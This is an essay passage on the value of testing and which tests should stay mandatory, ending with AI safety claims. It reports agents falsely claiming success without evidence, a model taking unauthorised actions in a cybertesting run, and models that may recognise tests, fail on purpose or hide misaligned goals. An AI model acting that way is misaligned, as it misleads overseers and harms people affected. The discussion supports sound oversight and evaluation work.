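Predictions that explain half the variance halve the number of measurements needed, but only if they are the right size. Doubling or tripling the predictions leaves R² at 0.5, yet doubled predictions don't reduce the number of measurements at all, and tripled ones make the estimate much worse. According to Song and colleagues, predictions make the estimate worse whenever their variance, Var(*f*), is more than twice their covariance with the measured outcomes, Cov(*Y*, *f*).

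A later version of the method reduces this problem by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ. A weight of one half corrects the doubled predictions, and a weight of zero removes the unrelated ones. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a rule of thumb for this version. With plentiful predictions and the best weight, the number of measurements needed falls by a fraction of about R². An R² of 0.5 halves the number, whatever the scale of the predictions, and an R² of 0.9 cuts it by up to 90 percent.

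Someone has to estimate the best weight from the same few measurements, though, and may get it wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the weighted version does worse than measurements alone. If the data follow bell curves, the correlation between predictions and measurements has to be greater than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

With 18 measurements, the threshold is a correlation of 0.25. Predictions with an R² of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.71, well above that, but a weak predictor can make a small study less precise. A laboratory with few measurements should therefore have other evidence that the agent is good at this kind of question before using its predictions.

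Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on several real datasets by hiding most of the measurements. In one test, they needed 799 measured examples to show that certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure. They needed only 316 when they added predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Treating the predictions as measurements gave a precise estimate that greatly exaggerated the link. In a study of gene activity, predictions reduced the number of measurements needed by less, from 900 to 764.

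The method also requires that the predictor hasn't learned from the measured cases. Song and colleagues call breaking this requirement "double-dipping". It makes the predictor's errors smaller on the measured cases than on the rest, so the correction is too small and the final estimate looks too certain. When a language model's training data is unknown, new measurements are the safest way to avoid this.

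Chen, Guo and Li show that when a study measures the same people before and after a treatment, the saving depends on how well the predictions track each person's change. A model that describes people accurately but can't predict who will change would save almost nothing.

The result is an average over many cases. The corrected figure of 7.5 is a good estimate for the whole collection, but it doesn't establish whether electrolyte A meets its requirement of 8.5. An agent concerned only with A still has to decide whether to measure it.

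### The chance that the argument is flawed

With enough tests, random checks can reveal an error rate of one in ten or one in a thousand. They can't confirm a claim that something has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, so people have to rely on an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write *r* for the calculated risk, ε for the chance that the argument is flawed, and *q* for the chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then

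$$r\,(1-\varepsilon)+q\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and even if it is flawed, we think a disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}.$$

That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

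The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can have a serious flaw without being retracted. They divide flaws into wrong background theories, models that leave something out, and calculation mistakes. They attribute Kelvin's error to radioactivity, which mattered less than the flow of heat in the Earth's interior. Their mistake doesn't affect the formula, and if anything it supports their point that a convincing argument can be wrong.

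Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before physicists switched on a collider at Brookhaven, New York, some people worried that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw hadn't hidden a larger danger, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

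Quoting an even smaller probability doesn't help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that changing the figure to 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists argued that the black holes should evaporate at once, and also that if dangerous ones could survive, cosmic rays would have produced some that destroyed stars astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both are flawed one time in a million. But if the second is flawed one time in ten when the first is, both are flawed one time in 10,000. Different AI systems tend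 to make the same mistakes, so asking a second one to check a safety argument may add much less than it seems to.

The weakest part of the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a million in the example above, instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. The formula can show that a tiny calculated risk doesn't settle a question, but it can't give the correct risk.

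The same reasoning applies to everyday decisions. Suppose an agent calculates that A has a 0.1 percent chance of failing. But 5 percent of the agent's calculations are flawed, and if this one is flawed, A has a 50 percent chance of failing. Taking that into account, the chance of failure is about 2.6 percent. If failure means a loss of 100, a perfect test is worth 2.6, rather than the 0.1 implied by the agent's calculation.

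### Where expected value is contested

Even after an agent has allowed for flawed arguments, there is disagreement about how to use the resulting probability. The standard approach is to multiply this probability by the size of the loss. When Ord and colleagues wrote, there were about 6.5 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counted the same as 6,500 certain deaths. Some philosophers hold that people should be more averse to risk than this. Ord and colleagues avoid the dispute by relying only on a claim that both views accept, which is that the risk is at least as bad as the expected loss.

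Other critics worry that this gives tiny probabilities too much weight. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any far-fetched disaster story could justify stopping almost anything, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. This answer is convincing for pencils but less helpful for strangelets, because physicists could describe how a strangelet disaster might happen, though they thought it extremely unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that the objection hardly matters for AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

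Often nobody can give a single probability. If experts put the chance of a disaster somewhere between one in a million and one in 10,000, and the loss would be 1,000,000, a perfect test is worth between 1 and 100 to an agent that would otherwise act. A cautious rule is to judge each action by its expected value under the worst probability in the range. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem no longer holds in general under rules for handling such ranges. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that, with the cautious rule and a single decision, free evidence can lower the agent's worst-case expected value only if the agent isn't free to ignore it.

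Caution doesn't always favour more testing. Neth notes that some theories that allow people to be extra risk-averse also allow them to refuse free evidence. Many philosophers count this against those theories. Neth disagrees, because someone who maximises expected utility can also have good reason to refuse free evidence if they aren't certain how they will update their beliefs.

In the standard calculation, irreversibility matters only because it makes the loss larger. A company that can stop production after one faulty battery might lose 10, while one that has already sold thousands might lose 100. This works well when someone can estimate the loss, but it is harder to defend when the loss would end all later decisions, because no later gain could make up for it. Someone who takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of being ruined. An expected-value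 calculation can count everything lost afterwards as part of the loss, but then the answer depends almost entirely on a number that people can't measure and strongly disagree about. This is one reason a society might make some tests compulsory instead of leaving each decision to a calculation.

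## Which tests should stay mandatory?

An agent deciding whether a test is worth running has to use its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If that estimate is too low, the agent may skip the test that would have exposed its mistake.

People also choose which tests to run while relying on assumptions that the omitted tests would have checked. Boeing's 737 MAX had a control system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. Boeing assumed that if this happened by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Its engineers tested an unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that they had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause one. A faulty sensor also sets off several other alarms, which make the problem much harder to recognise, so simulating one would have tested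 Boeing's assumption about pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### A fixed rule or the agent's judgment

Suppose a laboratory is thinking of requiring a test of every electrolyte that goes into a product. The rule changes nothing when the agent would have run the test anyway, so its value depends on the cases the agent would have skipped. Write *w* for the proportion of those cases in which the agent is wrong, *c* for the cost of a test, and *L* for the loss that catching an error prevents. If the test is perfect, the rule gains *wL* − *c* per skipped case on average, so it is worthwhile if

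$$w>\frac{c}{L}.$$

With a cost of 6 and a loss of 100, requiring the test is worthwhile only if the error rate *w* is above 6 percent. The agent applies the same inequality but uses its own estimate of *w*, so the overconfident agent in the earlier example skipped its test. It was wrong 20 percent of the time, so requiring the test would have gained 14 per case. If it had been wrong only 1 percent of the time, the requirement would have lost 5 per case.

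A fixed rule is therefore based on the error rate across many similar cases, which random checks can measure, rather than on the agent's opinion of one case. This is better if the agent can't tell which of its answers to trust, but wasteful if it can, as the human experts in *SciPredict* could.

Rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether anyone ran a test, but would have to repeat the agent's reasoning to judge whether the agent was right to skip one. So a good trigger is something an outsider can observe, such as "this compound will go into a person". "Test whenever the agent is unsure" is a poor trigger because the agent decides when it applies.

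### Actions that can't be undone

The main argument for requiring a test before an irreversible action is that a mistake can't be undone. An action that can be undone is itself a kind of test. For example, a company that ships ten batteries with electrolyte A and can take them back will learn whether A works while it can still change its mind. It won't have that chance if it seals A into ten thousand car batteries.

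The burden of such a rule depends on which actions count as irreversible. Almost every action is partly irreversible because it takes time, and waiting for a test is irreversible if a patient dies in the meantime. A workable rule would list specific actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data or releasing a modified organism outdoors.

Making an action reversible is often easier than testing it. Gupta's agent, for example, could have copied the files and kept the originals until it had checked the copies. But the belief that an action is reversible can be wrong. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, deleted the wrong database. The company then discovered that none of its five backup and copying methods had been working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier. Testing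 a backup by restoring it once, before anyone needs it, takes little work and would be a sensible requirement.

### Use outside the validated range

A good record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how an agent will do on unfamiliar ones. The pendulum program, which had data only from small swings, is an example. An agent may not notice that a case is unfamiliar, so there are good reasons for a rule that requires measurements in every such case.

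But a strict version of this rule would apply most of the time. Suppose an electrolyte recipe has ten ingredients, and each amount in a new recipe has a 90 percent chance of falling within the range the laboratory has tested. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten amounts fall within range is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The laboratory would have to test about two in three new recipes, including many whose differences from tested ones don't matter.

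Someone therefore has to choose the few quantities that define the validated range, and may choose wrongly. The engineers who validated a flat bone plate might not have guessed that curving it would triple one of the errors. It helps to write the range down before anyone wants to use the model, because people under pressure to finish a project tend to decide that the new case is similar enough. Replacing the AI model should also count as leaving the range.

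### First use in people

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered multiple organ failure but survived. The antibody attaches to a protein on immune cells, and researchers later found that the monkeys lacked this protein on the cells that caused the reaction in people.

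Since 1962, US law has required controlled trials in people before a company can sell a new drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although all looked promising beforehand. Some fail for commercial reasons, but the figure suggests that nobody can yet predict from theory, cells and animals which drugs will work.

Since 2022, US law has allowed companies to support a first human trial with cell tests or computer models instead of animal tests, but it still requires the human trials. Treatments against hazards such as anthrax are a partial exception, because researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to those hazards. The FDA may accept evidence from animals that such a treatment works, but the company must still test its safety in people. This exception removes only the unethical part of the human test, which seems a good model for other exceptions.

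### Results that other people will build on

When an agent works out the value of a test, it usually counts only the benefit to its own decision. In the earlier example, an agent that was 95 percent sure of electrolyte A and stood to lose 10 from a mistake gained 0.5 from a perfect test. If 40 companies rely on the published result and each would lose 10 from the same mistake, the test is worth 20 to them together. Testing once at the source is also much cheaper than running 40 separate tests.

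No general law requires anyone to measure a result before publishing it, and a universal rule would be wasteful because most results are never used by anyone else. Labelling a result "predicted, not measured" would often be enough, as long as people measure it before relying on it. It is harder to decide what to require when an agent presents a result as a finding.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that agents should mainly look for ways in which a claim could fail. They argue that a programming agent can find out that its code is wrong by running it, while an agent that analyses existing medical data can keep changing its analysis without ever getting a result that rules out its conclusion. They would treat the agent's conclusion as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

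In a demonstration of the danger, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that for every extra 10 units of vitamin D, people scored 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95 percent confidence interval, 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported no evidence of a link.

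These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its figures per unit of vitamin D. Per 10 units, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, so it could have missed a link that small. Still, the experiment supports the worry about agents biased toward a particular answer, because someone who read only the two conclusions would think each analysis had settled the question, with opposite answers.

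Under Fa and Culjak's standard, every claim would come with the best available attempt to refute it. Publishers would ask for an analysis that others can run, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break it. Researchers have always known that they should test their claims this way, but they preferred to spend the time on the next paper. With agents, extra analyses take researchers almost no time, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

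POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, shows that part of this is feasible. It designs a series of tests that could count against a hypothesis and turns each result into an "e-value", a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It can then multiply the e-values to combine the evidence. If there is no real effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however many tests the system runs. Three tests with e-values of 4, 2 and 3 give a product of 24, which passes that threshold. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as biologists with doctorates, in much less time.

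But POPPER only analyses existing databases. Multiplying the evidence from its tests protects against chance results, but not against a test that has little to do with the hypothesis, and POPPER has accepted a false claim about gene regulation because of such a test. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design physical experiments that could refute a claim as well. Those experiments take far more time and money than another analysis.

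The requirement would also achieve little if the agent could choose an easy test. Suppose the agent is 70 percent sure that electrolyte A is stable. If A passed the charging test described earlier, which unstable electrolytes usually fail, the agent's confidence would rise to 96 percent. If the agent instead chose a test that 95 percent of stable electrolytes and 90 percent of unstable ones pass, a pass would raise its confidence only to 71 percent, yet it could truthfully report that it had tried to refute the claim and failed. Someone else should choose the test, or at least confirm beforehand that a false claim would probably fail it.

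### Gates that check for evidence

A less demanding requirement is that every result in a report must have a record showing that somebody ran the experiment. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that enforces this with two gates. Before the code runs, three agents check a list of the files and measurements that would count as success. Afterwards, a program looks up the run in a log, confirms that it finished, and checks that the files exist.

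Chen tried three versions on eight small machine-learning tasks, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now a very old model. Without gates, the agent reported success on all eight tasks but had evidence for none. Chen reports a false-claim rate of 25 percent with only the second gate and zero with both. The full system took 26 minutes, compared with 24 without gates.

The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest. Chen used essentially the same lookup as the second gate to decide whether a claim was false, so a system with that gate could hardly fail. According to Chen's case studies, the second gate blocked both of the claims behind the 25 percent. The first gate did save the time spent on those runs. But because the agent had left a placeholder in the list, the first gate also stopped a task that had succeeded without it.

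EviBound would probably catch an agent that invents a result after its code crashes. It does much less to catch a wrong conclusion. One sample list accepts any value from 0 to 5 for a measure of the model's error, so a model that had learned very little could pass. The agent that tried six ways to build a detector and concluded that nothing could work had real records of all six attempts.

Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that could run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising ideas without a person. Seven only reran their code mechanically. Only one checked its results against an external measurement within the cycle, and that system predates agents built on language models.

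Even a physical experiment may not be enough if nobody checks how the agent interprets the result. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. When identifying the product is the hard part, a mandatory test should include an independent check of the measurement.

### Claims that an AI system is safe

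A developer that argues its own model is safe is in much the same position as Boeing's engineers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such misalignment had escaped notice, the company thought it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe.

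METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

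An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can be fairly strong, since people can test abilities directly. They can give the model a harmless equivalent of a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. A model might fail on purpose, but hiding an ability consistently across many tasks is difficult.

Good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a model's goals if the model can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has harmful goals (all these numbers are invented). A harmless model passes every behavioural test 99 percent of the time, and a harmful one that recognises the tests passes 90 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance of harmful goals is

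$$\frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.02\times 0.90+0.98\times 0.99}\approx 1.8\%.$$

If the harmful model couldn't recognise the tests and passed only 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent. Finding out whether a model recognises tests can therefore be more useful than running more tests of the same kind. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its argument, and METR (2026) had already recommended more research on it in March.

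An argument from limited abilities also stops holding as models improve. METR (2025) relied partly on the same argument a year earlier, when the models were much weaker. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, this time from AI that automates research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Requiring new ability tests for each substantially stronger model would deal with this, as long as the tests remained hard enough. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative.

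Sometimes the tests don't work. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), METR tried and failed in June to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software by itself.

Outside tests can provide evidence that a company's own report lacks, as METR's review of Anthropic's previous report shows. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

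Checks that safeguards are switched on should also stay mandatory. Anthropic uses filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, a total of 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. The company would probably have found the gap on the first day if it had sent a harmless test request, one that the filters should block, through every route into the model.

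The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it doesn't specify a result that a model must achieve. Developers can also compare their predictions with what happens after release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI simulated a model's deployment to predict how often it would misbehave, and that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That is quite accurate, but the method could only predict misbehavior that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, slightly rarer misbehavior could still happen thousands of times daily.

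### When the test does the harm

Compulsory tests can cost lives through delay. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 people a year if it works and kill 200 a year if it doesn't. With a 10 percent chance of working, using it straight away would cost 80 lives a year on average, so a trial is clearly better. With a 50 percent chance, using it straight away would save 400 a year on average. A perfect two-year trial would raise this to 500 a year afterwards, because doctors would drop the treatment if it failed, but they would save nobody during the trial. It would take eight more years to make up for the delay. As predictions improve, more cases will look like the second one, and the argument for a fixed requirement will get weaker. (The example assumes that without a trial nobody would notice the deaths, which is too pessimistic for some treatments and realistic for others.)

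Tests can mislead. Researchers wrongly concluded from tests on monkeys that the drug TGN1412 was safe to give to people. Tests can also harm their subjects. US aviation rules require manufacturers to show that a full airliner can be evacuated in 90 seconds, and in 1991 a volunteer was paralysed in one of these demonstrations. The rules now let manufacturers combine analysis with smaller tests if that gives equivalent information.

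AI tests can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test, a model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which they no longer do as standard.

Staged testing reduces harm by starting small and stopping if something goes wrong. In the TGN1412 trial, doctors gave the drug to the volunteers about ten minutes apart, so all six had received it before anyone became seriously ill. European guidelines now advise giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to anyone else.

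Suppose a drug seriously harms each person who takes it with a probability of 30 percent. A trial that gives it to 111 people at once will harm about 33. If doctors instead treat one person, then ten, then a hundred, and stop after any stage in which someone is harmed, the average is

$$0.3+0.7\times 3+0.7^{11}\times 30\approx 3.$$

If the drug harms only 1 percent of people, staging reduces the average only from 1.1 to 1.0, because the early groups are too small to reveal the problem. After *n* people have taken a drug without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence, for groups of more than about thirty). Giving the drug to a hundred people without harm therefore can't rule out a harm that affects 3 percent of patients.

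Testing in stages works only if the harm appears before the next stage and grows with the size of the test. The effects of a slow poison may not appear in time. A model that behaves well while it has few powers might behave differently when it has more, and Anthropic accepts that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Some tests can't be tried on a small scale first. Physicists couldn't ignite a small part of the atmosphere to see whether the rest would burn, but they could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which was the most uncertain number in their calculation. When even a measurement like that is impossible, the best remaining requirement is an analysis by people who have no stake in the answer and didn't help with the original analysis.

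Reviewers' independence depends partly on what they can see and publish. For the October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR had much more access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details would have helped its competitors. The greater access helped METR judge the question better the second time, but readers could check less of its reasoning. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could partly solve this problem, but everyone else would still have to trust the inspector.

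### A minimum check for each situation

The table is based on these arguments, not on an existing standard. It lists the minimum testing that seems reasonable, and existing laws often require more.

| Situation | Minimum check | What would justify relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| An action can't be undone | Try it on a copy or a small batch, and restore any backup once | A measured error rate on similar actions that is low enough for the possible loss |
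| The case is outside the validated range | Measure several new cases that someone other than the agent chose | Accurate predictions for those cases, recorded before the measurements |
| First use in people | Laboratory tests for likely harms, then a trial that starts with one person | Trials in people of a nearly identical product; for animal tests, a replacement that predicts human harm at least as well |
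| Others will build on the result | A traceable record, and a test that a false claim would probably fail | A clear label saying that it is a prediction, or a machine-checked proof if the claim is mathematical |
| An AI system is said to be safe | Outside tests of its abilities, and regular tests that each safeguard is running | For a minor update, measurements showing that its abilities have barely changed |
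| The test could itself cause a disaster | Measure the most doubtful inputs, get an independent analysis, and start small if possible | Direct evidence that the disaster can't happen, such as natural events that are more extreme than the test |

Neither the agent nor anyone who profits from skipping the test should decide when the evidence in the last column is good enough. Dropping a requirement all at once is also risky, because the laboratory then stops collecting the evidence that would show whether dropping it was a mistake. For tests it runs often, a laboratory could go from testing every case to testing a random one in twenty, and return to testing every case if the error rate rose.
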